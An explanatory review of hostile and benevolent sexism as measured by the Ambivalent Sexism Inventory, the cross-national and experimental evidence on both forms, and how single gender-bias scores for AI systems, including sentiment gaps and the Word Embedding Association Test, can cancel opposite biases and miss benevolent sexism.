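# Hostile and Benevolent Sexism and the Measurement of Gender Bias in AI Systems

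## Hostile sexism, benevolent sexism and gender-bias scores

In *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* (1996), the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske published a 22-item questionnaire that measures both hostile and benevolent sexism. Agreeing with "Women are too easily offended", a hostile item, or "Women should be cherished and protected by men", a benevolent one, raises a person's score. Most readers will recognise the first statement as sexist because it insults women, but the second sounds affectionate. Glick and Fiske argued that the two kinds of belief coexist and together sustain inequality between the sexes, a view they called ambivalent sexism theory. Researchers have since looked for both kinds in AI systems, which can pick up either from the human writing they learn from.

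Hostile sexism means openly negative beliefs about women, for example that they are incompetent or seek control over men. Benevolent sexism means beliefs that feel positive to the holder but tie women to dependent roles, for example that women are purer than men and need their protection. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI) is a questionnaire that has eleven items on each form of sexism and scores each form separately from 0 to 5.

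"Benevolent" describes how the belief feels to the person who holds it, so it is fair to ask whether such a belief is sexism. *Beyond Prejudice as Simple Antipathy* (Glick, Fiske and colleagues, 2000) counts an attitude as sexist if it helps to justify women's lower status, whatever feeling comes with it. Psychologists had long followed Gordon Allport's 1954 definition of prejudice as an antipathy, which a man who idealizes his wife does not feel towards her. Under the 2000 paper's test, the label would be wrong if benevolent sexism had no connection with women's actual position in society, so the study compared 19 countries to look for one.

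Benevolent sexism requires a belief about women as women, so ordinary kindness, such as carrying a box for a colleague with a bad back, does not count. Bareket and Fiske, who reviewed 654 studies that used the ASI, give the example of a boss who may mean well but holds back a woman's development by giving her simpler or safer tasks. Single acts are often hard to classify, since a man may hold a door open out of courtesy or because he believes women are weak. The ASI avoids this problem by asking about general beliefs.

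People overlook benevolent sexism largely because it seems warm. In three studies with 768 participants, Hopkins-Doyle, Sutton and colleagues (2018), in *Flattering to deceive*, found that women remembered meeting benevolent sexism more often than hostile sexism but protested against it less, because they saw it as warm. Glick (2013), in *BS at Work*, describes job-selection experiments in which a recruiter made remarks modelled on either the hostile or the benevolent half of the ASI. Women thought a recruiter who made the benevolent remarks was no more sexist than one who made no sexist remarks.

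People also misjudge how the two forms are related. Scores on the two halves of the ASI tend to rise together. But when Hopkins-Doyle and colleagues described men as high in benevolent sexism, participants took those men to be lower in hostile sexism and more supportive of gender equality. In the thesis *Chivalry is far from dead*, participants likewise judged a man who rejected benevolent sexism to be more hostile to women, and more likely to commit domestic violence, than a man who endorsed it.

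### Three domains, six components

*Hostile and benevolent sexism* (Glick and Fiske, 1997) places both forms in three domains: power, perceived differences between the sexes, and sexuality. Each domain has a hostile component and a benevolent counterpart. The hostile examples below are ASI items that Barreto and Doyle use as illustrations in *Benevolent and hostile sexism in a shifting global context*, and the last is shortened. The benevolent examples come from Glick and colleagues.

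| Domain | Hostile component | Benevolent component |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalism | Dominative paternalism: "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men." | Protective paternalism: women ought to be rescued first in emergencies. |
| Gender differentiation | Competitive gender differentiation: "Women exaggerate problems they have at work." | Complementary gender differentiation: women are more pure than men. |
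| Heterosexuality | Heterosexual hostility: once a man commits to a woman, she tries to keep him "on a tight leash". | Heterosexual intimacy: every man ought to have a woman he adores. |

Paternalism assumes that men should be in charge. In its dominative form, men defend that position and see a woman who wants influence as a usurper. In its protective form, men shield women and provide for them, and women give up some of their freedom in return.

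Gender differentiation covers beliefs about what each sex is good at. In the competitive version, people believe that only men have the qualities high positions require, so they dismiss a woman's complaints about her treatment at work as excuses. In the complementary version, they credit women with virtues such as moral sense or good taste, but Barreto and Doyle note that these are in areas that matter little for status and power.

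The third domain covers desire. Here, hostile sexism involves a fear that women use sex to manipulate men, while benevolent sexism involves the belief that a man is incomplete without a woman's love, however much he achieves.

The theory divides both hostile and benevolent sexism into three components, but when Glick and Fiske analysed which ASI items people answer alike, only the benevolent items fell into the three expected groups. The hostile items formed a single group. EMERGE's *Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI)*, a page for survey researchers, accordingly lists the benevolent items under three headings and the eleven hostile items in one block. Researchers can therefore report three benevolent subscores with some confidence, while the three hostile components remain theoretical distinctions. Examples of these components also do not always match across sources. *The development of ambivalent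 sexism* (Leaper, 2024) illustrates competitive gender differentiation with the view that a wife should not have a much more successful career than her husband, which is not among the 22 items on EMERGE's list.

The ASI's measure of hostile sexism also differs from Glick and Fiske's definition of it. They considered items that flatly asserted women's inferiority, but left them out because American respondents rejected them so strongly. The remaining items mostly express resentment, claiming that women complain, demand favours, take offence and manipulate. Someone who believes that women are as able as men can therefore still get a high hostile score.

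### Where the two forms come from

Glick and colleagues trace both forms of sexism to conditions that they think most human societies share. Men hold more structural power, meaning control over institutions such as government and business. Groups with more power tend to spread beliefs that explain why they deserve it, and hostile sexism is one such belief. But men also depend on women as partners, as mothers of their children and for work in the home. This dependence gives women some power in close relationships and gives men a reason to think well of them. In their account, it also produces benevolent sexism, a set of beliefs in which women are precious and men must look after them. These beliefs still cast men as protectors and providers, so they leave men's power unchanged.

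Sexism is unusual among prejudices because a sexist person can still want close relationships with women, and Glick shows how this can make a measure of prejudice miss sexism. Psychologists once measured prejudice by social distance, asking how close a contact with another group a person would accept. Friendship and marriage counted as close contact, and they took willingness to marry into the group as a sign of no prejudice against it. That test would classify a man who wants a wife but no female colleagues as unprejudiced against women.

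A person can hold both hostile and benevolent beliefs without feeling torn if they apply them to different women. Glick and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who scored high on both scales combined hostility towards career women with affection for homemakers. Hostile sexism then punishes women who leave the traditional role, while benevolent sexism rewards those who stay in it. Benevolent sexism also gives a man an excuse for his hostility, since he can think of himself as a friend to women and believe that only certain women have earned it.

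Researchers cannot test this explanation directly because they cannot vary the balance of power between the sexes in an experiment. Barreto and Doyle report one finding that fits it. Having more children predicted stronger benevolent sexism two years later, but benevolent sexism did not predict having more children, which suggests that people may adopt the belief to make sense of roles they already occupy. This finding concerns individuals, however, and a theory about whole societies needs more evidence. The explanation is also about heterosexual men and women. Leaper proposes extending it to prejudice against people who do not conform to gender norms, though men's dependence on women explains less of that prejudice.

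### What AI researchers measure

Beliefs of both kinds leave traces in writing, and AI systems that handle language learn from writing. The simplest place to look for these traces is a word embedding, a list of numbers (often a few hundred) that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, adjusting them until words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. Researchers can then check whether "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he", and they treat the gap as a record of how the writers of the text used those words. Because a word embedding contains no sentences, finding "woman" close to "pure" reveals an association but not what anybody claimed about women.

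A language model is an AI system trained to predict what comes next in a passage of text. With enough training it can answer a questionnaire, judge a case or write a letter of recommendation, so researchers can examine whole statements and decisions. Developers of chat assistants train the model further, using human ratings or written rules to steer it towards helpful and inoffensive answers. This training probably removes insults more thoroughly than it removes patronising compliments, since fewer raters will object to a compliment.

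To analyse thousands of outputs, researchers often use a second program, called a classifier, to sort or score the text. A sentiment classifier rates how positive or negative a passage is. A toxicity classifier estimates how likely readers are to find it rude, abusive or hateful. Developers usually build these classifiers from examples that people have labelled, so the results depend on what those people noticed. The sentence about cherishing and protecting women contains only kind words, and a classifier of either type would probably not flag it. Adding more examples from the same labellers will not fix this if they share the blind spot that Hopkins-Doyle and colleagues found.

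Sentiment is close to what psychologists call valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a word or description is. Dominance is how much power or control a word conveys. Researchers have collected ratings of both from ordinary readers for thousands of words. A word can be fairly pleasant but low in dominance, like "delicate", or unpleasant but high in dominance, like "tyrant". Hostile and benevolent sexism differ in valence, but both place women below men in power, so dominance ratings might detect this lower status in benevolent text when valence ratings miss it.

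According to the stereotype content model, which Fiske, Glick and others developed, people judge social groups on a similar pair of qualities, warmth (whether the group seems friendly and well-meaning) and competence (whether it seems capable). Psychologists have repeatedly found that people evaluate women more favourably than men, a tendency known as the women-are-wonderful effect. The advantage is mostly in warmth, and Barreto and Doyle note that people describe men more favourably in the areas that determine status. *Nasty or nice?* (Lemonaki and Leman, 2017) gives the example of someone who explains the large number of female nurses by saying that women are more compassionate and so better suited to the job. The remark is friendly, but it also offers a reason for women to stay in the jobs they already have, and Lemonaki and Leman argue that such praise implies a lack of competence.

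In studies of written text, the corresponding terms are communal and agentic words. Communal words describe caring and kindness, such as "helpful" or "gentle". Agentic words describe ability, drive and leadership, such as "ambitious" or "confident". Researchers count both kinds in documents like reference letters, where a writer can praise a candidate highly without mentioning whether she could run a department.

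### One score for two forms

A gender-bias score is a single number that summarises how differently an AI system describes or treats women and men. A researcher might ask a language model to continue a hundred sentences about women and the same hundred about men, rate the continuations with a sentiment classifier, and subtract one average from the other. A score of zero means the classifier detected no average difference, and the sign of any other score shows which sex received more positive text. Other scores compare distances between words in an embedding, or count how often a model changes its decision when only the gender in a case changes. Developers and researchers use these scores to rank systems and to check whether an attempt to reduce bias has worked.

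Sentiment scores may miss bias against women. Glick reports that Biernat, Tocci and Williams (2012) examined a Wall Street law firm's evaluations of its junior lawyers. The written comments on women contained more words like "excellent" and "stellar" than the comments on men, so a sentiment score computed from the comments alone would have indicated a bias in favour of women. But men did better on the numerical ratings, which the firm relied on for promotion. In their comments, evaluators also mentioned more than 14% of the men as possible future partners, compared with 6% of the women. Glick concludes that the evaluators praised women by a lower, benevolently sexist standard, though the figures he cites do not include any measure of the evaluators' beliefs.

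One gender-bias score might stand for both forms of sexism if they tend to occur together in AI systems, as they do in people. A good measure of hostile sexism would then also indicate benevolent sexism. But if training has separated the two, a system could do well on that measure because it never insults women, yet still write about them as people in need of protection.

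## What studies of people show about the two forms

People who score high on hostile sexism also tend to score high on benevolent sexism, but the correlation is too weak to predict one score reliably from the other. Most of the evidence comes from the ASI questionnaire.

### How the inventory works

People who take the ASI rate each statement from 0 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). There is no neutral answer, since 2 means slight disagreement and 3 slight agreement. Each score is the average of eleven ratings, so people with quite different views can get the same score. Someone who strongly agrees with the four benevolent statements about romantic love, such as "Men are incomplete without women", and strongly disagrees with the other seven gets a benevolent score of 1.8. Someone who slightly disagrees with nearly all eleven gets about the same score.

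For their 1996 paper, Glick and Fiske ran six studies with 2,250 respondents and compared ASI scores with other measures. Hostile scores correlated moderately to strongly with older questionnaires about blatant sexism, such as the Attitudes Toward Women Scale of 1972. Benevolent scores had little or no correlation with other sexism questionnaires once the researchers controlled for hostile scores. Glick and colleagues take this as a sign that the benevolent items measure something those questionnaires missed. A sceptic could argue that the items do not measure sexism at all, so the case for calling them a measure of sexism depends on what else benevolent scores predict.

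The grouping of the items into one hostile block and three benevolent themes came from American respondents. To test whether it holds elsewhere, Glick and colleagues ran a confirmatory factor analysis on data from 19 countries. They specified several groupings, or sets of factors, in advance and calculated how well people's answers fitted each one, on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. In the American sample, a single sexism factor scored .76, two correlated factors scored .90 and the original grouping scored .95. The original grouping fitted best in 16 of the 19 countries. The exceptions were Japan, Cuba and Colombia, and the Cuban and Colombian samples had fewer than 300 people each. Hostile and benevolent sexism were less clearly separate in some countries, such as South Korea, where one factor fitted about as well as two.

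The benevolent half of the ASI is less precise than the hostile half. Internal consistency, or how closely people's answers within a scale agree, ranged from .68 to .89 for the hostile scale and from .53 to .84 for the benevolent one, and researchers usually hope for at least .70. The benevolent scale covers three themes, which naturally lowers its consistency, but the three subscores did no better on their own, averaging between .54 and .61. The subscores are more useful for comparing large groups than for describing one person.

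### How closely the two scores agree

A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that two scores have in common. In American samples, hostile and benevolent scores usually have a correlation of .40 to .50, so they share roughly a fifth of their variation. Across the 19 countries, the average correlation was .37 among women and .23 among men, or about 14% and 5% shared variation. The correlations ranged from .64 among Spanish women to −.14 among men in Botswana, which was not reliably different from zero.

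*The Global Decline in Sexism* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,097 samples from 81 countries, confirms that people with higher hostile scores also tend to have higher benevolent scores. Its supplement gives coefficients of .55 for women and .40 for men in a check that leaves out the Spanish samples. These are not directly comparable with the correlations from 2000, but both sets are positive. The coefficients also depend heavily on data from the United States, which supplied 39% of the samples.

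Much of the link between hostile and benevolent sexism seems to come from people who reject both. Glick and colleagues split each national sample into a more hostile and a less hostile half. The two scores correlated at .26 on average in the less hostile halves but only .07 in the more hostile halves. Splitting a sample this way lowers both correlations, but it does not explain why one fell so much further. The researchers suggest that egalitarian people recognise benevolent sexism and reject it along with the hostile kind. They also suggest that many sexist people lean towards one form and are not ambivalent, which fits poorly with the theory's name, ambivalent sexism.

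National averages show a very different pattern from individual scores. In countries where men scored high on hostile sexism, they almost always scored high on benevolent sexism too (a correlation of .89), and the correlation for women was the same. Both findings can be true because a country can have many people high in hostile sexism and many high in benevolent sexism without their being the same people. A language model learns from the writing of a whole population, so the national correlation may be the better guide to what is in its training data. If so, most models would be trained on plenty of both forms before any developer tries to remove either.

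### What each form predicts

Glick and colleagues asked people in 12 of the countries to write down up to ten traits they associated with women and to rate each from −3 (extremely negative) to 3 (extremely positive). The answers included "tender" and "warm", but also "sly" and "touchy". People with higher hostile scores gave more negative traits, and people with higher benevolent scores gave more positive ones, when the other ASI score was held constant. Of the 24 correlations, 22 were statistically significant, though none was larger than .43. The results were less consistent when the researchers analysed men and women separately. A person who scores high on both scales could write a list whose average rating looks neutral.

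The two forms are also associated with somewhat different outlooks. Barreto and Doyle report that hostile sexism correlates most consistently with social dominance orientation, a view of the world as a contest between groups for superiority, and benevolent sexism with right-wing authoritarianism, which psychologists link to seeing the world as dangerous and wanting security. People who fear disease more and men who feel anxious about their relationships also score higher on benevolent sexism.

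The two forms also predict different attitudes to violence. Only hostile sexism predicts how likely men think they would be to sexually harass a woman. Both forms predict blaming the victim of a rape, but benevolent sexism does so mainly when she knew the attacker, apparently because people assume she invited his attention. People high in benevolent sexism also recommend lighter sentences for attackers the victim knew. As ways to prevent violence, people high in hostile sexism favour telling women to avoid danger and are less supportive of measures to restrain men, while people high in benevolent sexism support both.

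Bareket and Fiske interpret results like these to mean that hostile sexism resists women's gaining power, while benevolent sexism fits women into traditional roles. If they are right, hostile scores should better predict open rejection, and benevolent scores should better predict patronising treatment. The experiments on work largely support these predictions.

### Comparing countries

To test the claim that benevolent sexism supports inequality, Glick and colleagues compared national sexism scores with two United Nations indices. One covers women's health, education and living standards, and the other covers women's share of earned income, senior and professional jobs and seats in parliament. A negative correlation means women fare worse where sexism scores are higher.

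| National average | Health, education and living standards | Income, jobs and parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Men's hostile score | −.47 | −.53 |
| Men's benevolent score | −.40 | −.43 |
| Women's hostile score | .03 | −.38 |
| Women's benevolent score | −.32 | −.42 |

The correlations for men's benevolent scores are nearly as large as those for their hostile scores, but only the hostile ones are statistically significant. The study had more than 15,000 participants, but this analysis counts each country as one case, and with so few countries a correlation must reach about .47 to be significant. The national averages on the two forms are also so closely correlated that the researchers could not separate their effects. Only the Dutch sample was broadly representative of its country's population.

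Zawisza, Kosakowska-Berezecka, Glick and colleagues repeated the comparison across 62 nations in *Worse for Women, Bad for All* (2025). According to Anglia Ruskin University's *Towards Gender Harmony*, the survey they used ran from January 2018 to February 2020 and mostly reached undergraduates. The university's *Study reveals gender equality benefits everyone* reports 29,518 participants. In countries with higher average benevolent sexism, people were more accepting of partner violence against women, fewer women were in paid work, and the gap between the sexes in domestic labour was wider. Higher national averages for either hostile or benevolent sexism were associated with lower economic productivity, more collective violence and less democratic politics.

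The University of Gdańsk's *Sexism harms everyone* reports that the two forms correlated strongly in all the countries studied, and that each extra point of sexism on the 0 to 5 scale went with about nine months less healthy life for both men and women. Poverty is an obvious rival explanation, since poorer countries also had higher sexism scores. The new study makes it much less likely that the results from 2000 were peculiar to the 19 countries sampled, but it is a larger cross-sectional study of the same kind, and Glick is an author of both.

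In the 2025 meta-analysis, countries where men scored higher on hostile sexism had more gender inequality, though the association was weaker in later samples. But in the supplement to *The Global Decline in Sexism*, higher benevolent scores among men went with lower inequality on a United Nations index, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This may be partly a statistical artefact, because the estimates for two closely linked scores can easily have opposite signs when a model includes both. Still, the link between national levels of hostile sexism and inequality now has firmer support than the link for benevolent sexism.

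The direction of causation is also uncertain. Ambivalent sexism theory holds that male dominance gives rise to sexist beliefs, which then help to preserve it. The meta-analysis found no evidence that greater inequality in a country predicts stronger sexism of either kind. There is better support for the claim that sexism helps to preserve male dominance. *Sexism and Gender Inequality Across 57 Societies* found in data collected over time that sexism predicted later increases in inequality, but it did not separate the two forms, so the effect cannot be assigned to either one.

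### Where women outscore men

Men scored higher than women on hostile sexism in all 19 countries of the 2000 study. The gap on benevolent sexism was usually smaller, and nine countries had no reliable difference. Women scored higher than men on benevolent sexism in Botswana, Cuba, Nigeria and South Africa, which also had the highest overall sexism scores.

Glick and colleagues explain this as a kind of self-defence. Where many men are hostile, women have more to gain from a code that obliges men to protect them, even if they must accept a dependent role in return. Psychologists call this the protection racket, since men as a group supply both the threat and the protection. In line with this explanation, Barreto and Doyle cite evidence that individual women endorse benevolent sexism more when they believe men's attitudes are hostile, and when something has heightened their fear of crime.

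The pattern across countries has now appeared three times. In the 62-nation study, women outscored men on benevolent sexism in six of the ten most hostile nations. The meta-analysis found the same in seven of its ten most hostile countries, while men outscored women in all ten of the least hostile. But the supplement calculated the margins of error, which earlier studies with one sample per country could not do, and they were so wide that it draws no conclusion. The results from the original four countries call for further caution because the benevolent scale had its lowest internal consistency there, between .53 and .57, so the statements may have meant something different to people in those countries.

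### Experiments on the effects of benevolent sexism

Experiments can show whether benevolent sexism causes disadvantage, while surveys can show only that the two occur together. The best-known experiments are in *Insidious dangers of benevolent sexism* (Dardenne, Dumont and Bollier, 2007). Women imagined applying for a job and either read a message about the company or dealt with a male recruiter. The message or the recruiter's remarks were hostile, benevolent or neutral. They then took a problem-solving test they believed would decide who was hired. The women did worse after benevolent sexism than after hostile sexism.

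The researchers ran four experiments to narrow down why benevolent sexism lowered women's test performance. They ruled out that the women had simply noticed more sexism, found the situation less pleasant or stopped trying. The benevolent message included an unrequested offer of help, which might be insulting in itself, but the third experiment showed that the sexism caused the drop, not the offer. In the fourth, women who had met benevolent sexism reported more intrusive thoughts about whether they were competent, and these thoughts accounted statistically for the whole drop. Suppressing such thoughts takes up working memory, which leaves less of it for the test. A woman who hears an open insult can put it down to the speaker's prejudice, but that is harder to do with a kind remark.

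Dumont, Sarlet and Dardenne (2010), in *Be Too Kind to a Woman, She'll Feel Incompetent*, looked at self-image instead of test scores. They exposed 45 Belgian students to benevolent, hostile or neutral comments. After the benevolent comments, the women saw themselves as less competent and recalled more memories of being incompetent. Barreto and Doyle describe how the body's stress response also differs between the two forms. Hostile sexism produces a sharper initial jump in cardiovascular activity, but the body takes longer to return to normal after benevolent sexism.

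Grilli, Pacilli and Roccato failed to repeat the 2007 result in an Italian study, *Exposure to sexism impairs women's writing skills even before their evaluation*. They asked 85 women to imagine applying to a chemical factory that employed only men. In the benevolent version, the women read that the men "will cooperate and help you to get used to the job". The hostile version called women "the weaker sex" and accused feminists of exaggerating to win favours. Average test scores were 4.36 after the benevolent message, 4.89 after the hostile one and 3.78 after the neutral one, but scores varied too widely within each group for these differences to show an effect.

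Grilli and colleagues changed the original procedure by having the women write to a friend about the interview before the test, which may have helped them stop dwelling on it. A sample of 85 could also miss a small effect. While reading the letters, the researchers noticed that women exposed to either hostile or benevolent sexism had made more spelling and grammar errors. Because accidental findings are often due to chance, they ran a second study with 114 women and found the same result.

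There is fair evidence that both hostile and benevolent sexist remarks can disrupt what a woman is doing. The more striking claim, that benevolent sexism does more harm than hostile sexism, rests largely on work by Dardenne and a few close colleagues, and deserves a large replication by other researchers.

Masser and Abrams (2004) asked people who had completed the ASI to assess a candidate for a management job. Those with higher hostile scores were less willing to recommend a woman, while benevolent scores made no difference. Benevolent sexism affects how colleagues later treat women at work. According to Barreto and Doyle, it leads people to solve a woman's problem for her rather than show her how to solve it, and onlookers then judge her less competent, whether or not she asked for help. Watching an interviewer treat a female candidate in a benevolently sexist way also makes observers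 think her less worth hiring.

Another reason people overlook benevolent sexism is that they like the person who expresses it (Barreto and Ellemers, 2005). Most people picture a sexist as unpleasant, and a man who speaks warmly of women does not fit that picture. Women in such studies also feel less anger at benevolent remarks than at hostile ones.

### Disputes about the concept

Some psychologists question the theory's assumption that women are mistaken to like benevolently sexist men. *Benevolent Sexism and Mate Preferences* (Gul and Kupfer, 2019) found that women were more attracted to men with benevolently sexist attitudes, even though they recognised that such men could be patronising and undermining. The women expected these men to be more willing to protect, provide and commit. Strongly feminist women showed the same preference. On this account, women judge that a committed partner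 is worth the drawbacks.

Defenders of the theory can accept nearly all of this. Glick and colleagues argue that benevolent sexism works because it offers rewards. Barreto and Doyle report that women who endorse it see society as fairer and are more satisfied with their lives. But they also report that these women are more likely to give up an opportunity that a partner calls too risky, and that those who hold the romantic ideals that go with it are more dissatisfied when the couple faces conflict. The disagreement is over where the preference comes from. A general human preference for devoted partners should persist in equal societies, while a preference that women adopt for safety should fade as men become less hostile. The cross-country evidence is too imprecise to show whether it does. In either case, a trait that a woman values in a husband may still hold her back at work if her manager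 has it.

Another objection, which has some basis, is that the benevolent items measure something other than sexism, such as chivalry, religion or conservatism. Glick and colleagues compare the beliefs to medieval chivalry. Benevolent scores rise with religiosity among both Christians and Muslims, and even a simple reminder of religion can raise them. One study that Barreto and Doyle cite found that political conservatism explained more of the variation in sexism scores than a person's sex did. Some items hardly concern women's place, such as the claims that people need a romantic relationship with the other sex to be truly happy and that men should sacrifice their own well-being to provide for the women in their lives.

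The usual reply is that a religious or chivalrous belief can still keep women dependent. Chivalry casts men as protectors and women as needing protection. This is reasonable, but it does not show that a given high scorer believes women are weak. A devout man who prizes marriage and a man who thinks women cannot cope alone may get the same score. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to look at their answers to individual items, especially the ones about protection.

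Translation complicates comparisons between countries. The original ASI has six negatively worded statements, so disagreeing with them raises the score. Members of the 19-nation team reported that these rarely translated well, and the team dropped all six from the analysis, three from each half. The findings therefore rest on the other 16 statements and exclude the one about rescuing women first in a disaster. The team recommends that later studies use a version in which agreement always raises the score. It also calls fine-grained comparison of national averages "a dubious enterprise". Comparing men with women within one country is safer because both answered the same wording.

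To interpret an ASI score, readers need to know who answered and which version they took, as well as its language. Barreto and Doyle report that the benevolent scale performs poorly among African American and Latino respondents, and that hostile and benevolent scores do not significantly correlate among Black Americans. They also advise against using the ASI to compare heterosexual people with sexual minorities, because the two groups' answers follow different patterns. In the meta-analysis, men's hostile scores were .39 points higher on the full ASI than on shortened versions.

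Finally, people may not admit what they think. In the 19-nation study, one group of Spanish women had studied psychology for three years and had just attended a week-long seminar on gender. Their average hostile score was 1.09, more than half a point below that of women in any other country. They may have held unusually egalitarian views or seen what the questionnaire was for, and the researchers left them out of the comparisons of averages. Concealment may also have contributed to the slow decline in sexism scores since 1996. In the supplement to the meta-analysis, 79 of the 81 estimated national trends were downward, but people may have changed what they are willing to say faster than what they believe. Concealment probably affects hostile scores more than benevolent ones, because most people know that hostile statements sound bad, but few feel any need to hide the belief that women deserve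 protection.

### Favourable views of women and of men

The women-are-wonderful effect, which Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic described in 1994, is the tendency of both men and women to evaluate women more favorably than men. It can resemble benevolent sexism, but benevolent sexism also includes a view about how women should live. For example, someone who believes that women are on average kinder than men shows the effect, while someone who concludes that women therefore belong with children, under a husband's protection, holds a benevolently sexist belief.

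Three of the ASI's benevolent items credit women with greater purity, a finer moral sense or better taste, without mentioning a role or a need for protection. A person who simply thinks well of women could agree with all three. Some evidence suggests that this kind of praise affects women differently from protection. In one study that Barreto and Doyle describe, women who had experienced more protective paternalism had more self-doubt and lower self-esteem, while the opposite was true of women who had experienced more praise for their feminine qualities. However, Dardenne and colleagues found that both kinds worsened performance on a test, so praise may still harm women even if they feel better about it.

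In the trait-listing task, benevolent sexism scores explained at most about a tenth of the variation in how positively people described women. Most of the favourable feeling must have other sources, perhaps ordinary affection or seeing women do most of the caring. How positively someone describes women is therefore a weak indicator of their benevolent sexism.

Attitudes toward men also have hostile and benevolent forms, and Glick and Fiske wrote a companion questionnaire, the Ambivalence toward Men Inventory, to measure them. Its hostile half covers resentment of men as arrogant and domineering. Its benevolent half covers admiration for men as protectors and the belief that they need a woman to look after them at home. In *Bad but Bold*, Glick, Fiske and colleagues gave it to 8,360 people in 16 nations. Hostile and benevolent attitudes toward men rose together, and both rose with the two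 forms of sexism toward women. Resentment of men can accompany sexism against women because a person can resent men's dominance while regarding it as natural. Participants also described men as having less flattering but more powerful traits than women.

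## How a single gender-bias score can miss one form

A gender-bias score can be correct and still miss one form of sexism. Most measures start from a narrow definition of bias. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) reviewed 304 papers for *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* and found that even those that formally defined gender bias usually covered only one type.

### Opposite biases can cancel out

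Suppose a language model describes women and men in two roles, and a researcher rates the valence of each description from −1 (very unpleasant) to +1 (very pleasant). The ratings below are invented, but they follow the pattern that ambivalent sexism theory predicts, with praise for women in the traditional role and hostility towards women who leave it.

| Invented valence ratings | Homemaker | Ambitious professional | Average |
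|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Men | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average gap between ratings for women and men is 0, the same as for a model with no gender bias. But in each role, changing the person's gender shifts the rating by 0.6.

The average also depends on how often each role appears in the test. If there are three prompts about homemakers for every one about professionals, the women's average is +0.3 and the model seems to favour women. If the ratio is reversed, the same model's average for women is −0.3.

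A researcher could ignore the signs and average the sizes of the gaps, which gives 0.6. This shows that the model treats women and men differently, but a model that praised women warmly in both roles would also score 0.6. Readers need the result for each role to see the pattern.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The same cancellation can occur in the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people respond to pairs of words or images.

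WEAT uses four lists of words. X and Y are lists of target words, such as words for women and words for men. A and B are lists of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The calculation starts from cosine similarity, written cos(w, a), which compares the directions in which the embeddings of two words point. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For each target word w, the researcher calculates

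s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over every word a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over every word b in B)

A positive s means that the word lies closer to list A than to list B. The effect size, d, then compares the two target lists:

d = (mean of s over the words in X − mean of s over the words in Y) ÷ (standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y)

The standard deviation measures how spread out the s values are. Dividing by it puts different tests on a common scale from −2 to 2. A positive d means that the words in X lean towards A more than the words in Y do. The following example uses invented similarities.

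| Target word | Mean similarity to pleasant words (A) | Mean similarity to unpleasant words (B) | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman (X) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| girl (X) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| man (Y) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| boy (Y) | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The mean of s is 0.20 for the women's words and 0 for the men's words, and the standard deviation of all four values is about 0.14. The effect size is therefore 0.20 ÷ 0.14, or about 1.4. With real word lists, researchers also shuffle the target words between X and Y to see how often a random split gives a larger difference.

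Now suppose X contains "housewife" and "businesswoman", with invented s values of +0.6 and −0.6, and Y contains "househusband" and "businessman", both with s values of 0. Both lists have a mean of 0, so d is 0.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, proved that this can happen in general. They call a set of words biased if even one word that should be neutral is closer to one group than to another. By their definition, a trustworthy score is zero only when every word in the set is neutral, and WEAT's effect size does not meet that condition. *The SAME score* (2022) illustrates the problem with "secretary" and "engineer". If both words lean equally towards "she" and a researcher puts them in opposite target lists, their associations cancel.

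Schröder and colleagues say that WEAT can confirm a stereotype but cannot rule one out, which is a reason not to use it to certify that an embedding is unbiased. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) gives the same warning about a version for whole sentences. But people who rank systems or check whether a repair worked still treat a score near zero as a good result.

### Different patterns behind the same score

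A large effect size can be ambiguous too. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) repeated the ten tests from the 2017 paper with a multilevel version of WEAT. Comparing young people's names with old people's names on pleasantness gave an effect size of 1.21, and comparing musical instruments with weapons gave 1.53. Weapons were closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones, but old people's names were closer to pleasant words, only less so than young people's names.

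The first level of the multilevel test is the ordinary effect size. The second level gives each target list its own effect size, so a researcher can see whether old people's names lean towards pleasant words without comparing them with young people's names. Each target list can lean towards attribute list A, attribute list B or neither, so two target lists have nine possible patterns. The third level gives the average similarity and its standard deviation for each of the four pairings of a target list with an attribute list.

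The test of men's and women's names against career and family words had the largest effect size of the ten tests, 1.81. At the second level, which tests each set of names separately, only the women's names leaned significantly, towards family. Their average similarity was .23 to family words and .09 to career words, while the men's names were about equally similar to both (.16 and .18). The score therefore mostly reflects how writers associate women with family, though it could easily be read as also showing that they associate men with careers.

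Large scores can also come from tiny differences. When maths and arts words were tested against male and female words, the effect size was 1.05, but maths words were only .01 more similar to male words than to female ones, and arts words only .01 more similar to female words. The effect size was large because the difference was divided by a small standard deviation. Wolfe and colleagues also ran this test on embeddings of books from each decade since the 1810s. From the 1940s onwards, neither maths nor arts had a significant association with either sex. The effect size still fell to .07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s, so the rise is not good evidence that the stereotype revived.

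The multilevel test can show whether a favourable score for women comes from pleasant associations with women or unpleasant ones with men. It cannot fully solve the cancellation problem, because the second level still averages over the words within a list. The scores for "housewife" and "businesswoman" would offset each other in the women's list, and the only hint of this would be an unusually large standard deviation at the third level. It is safer to test words like "housewife" separately from words like "businesswoman".

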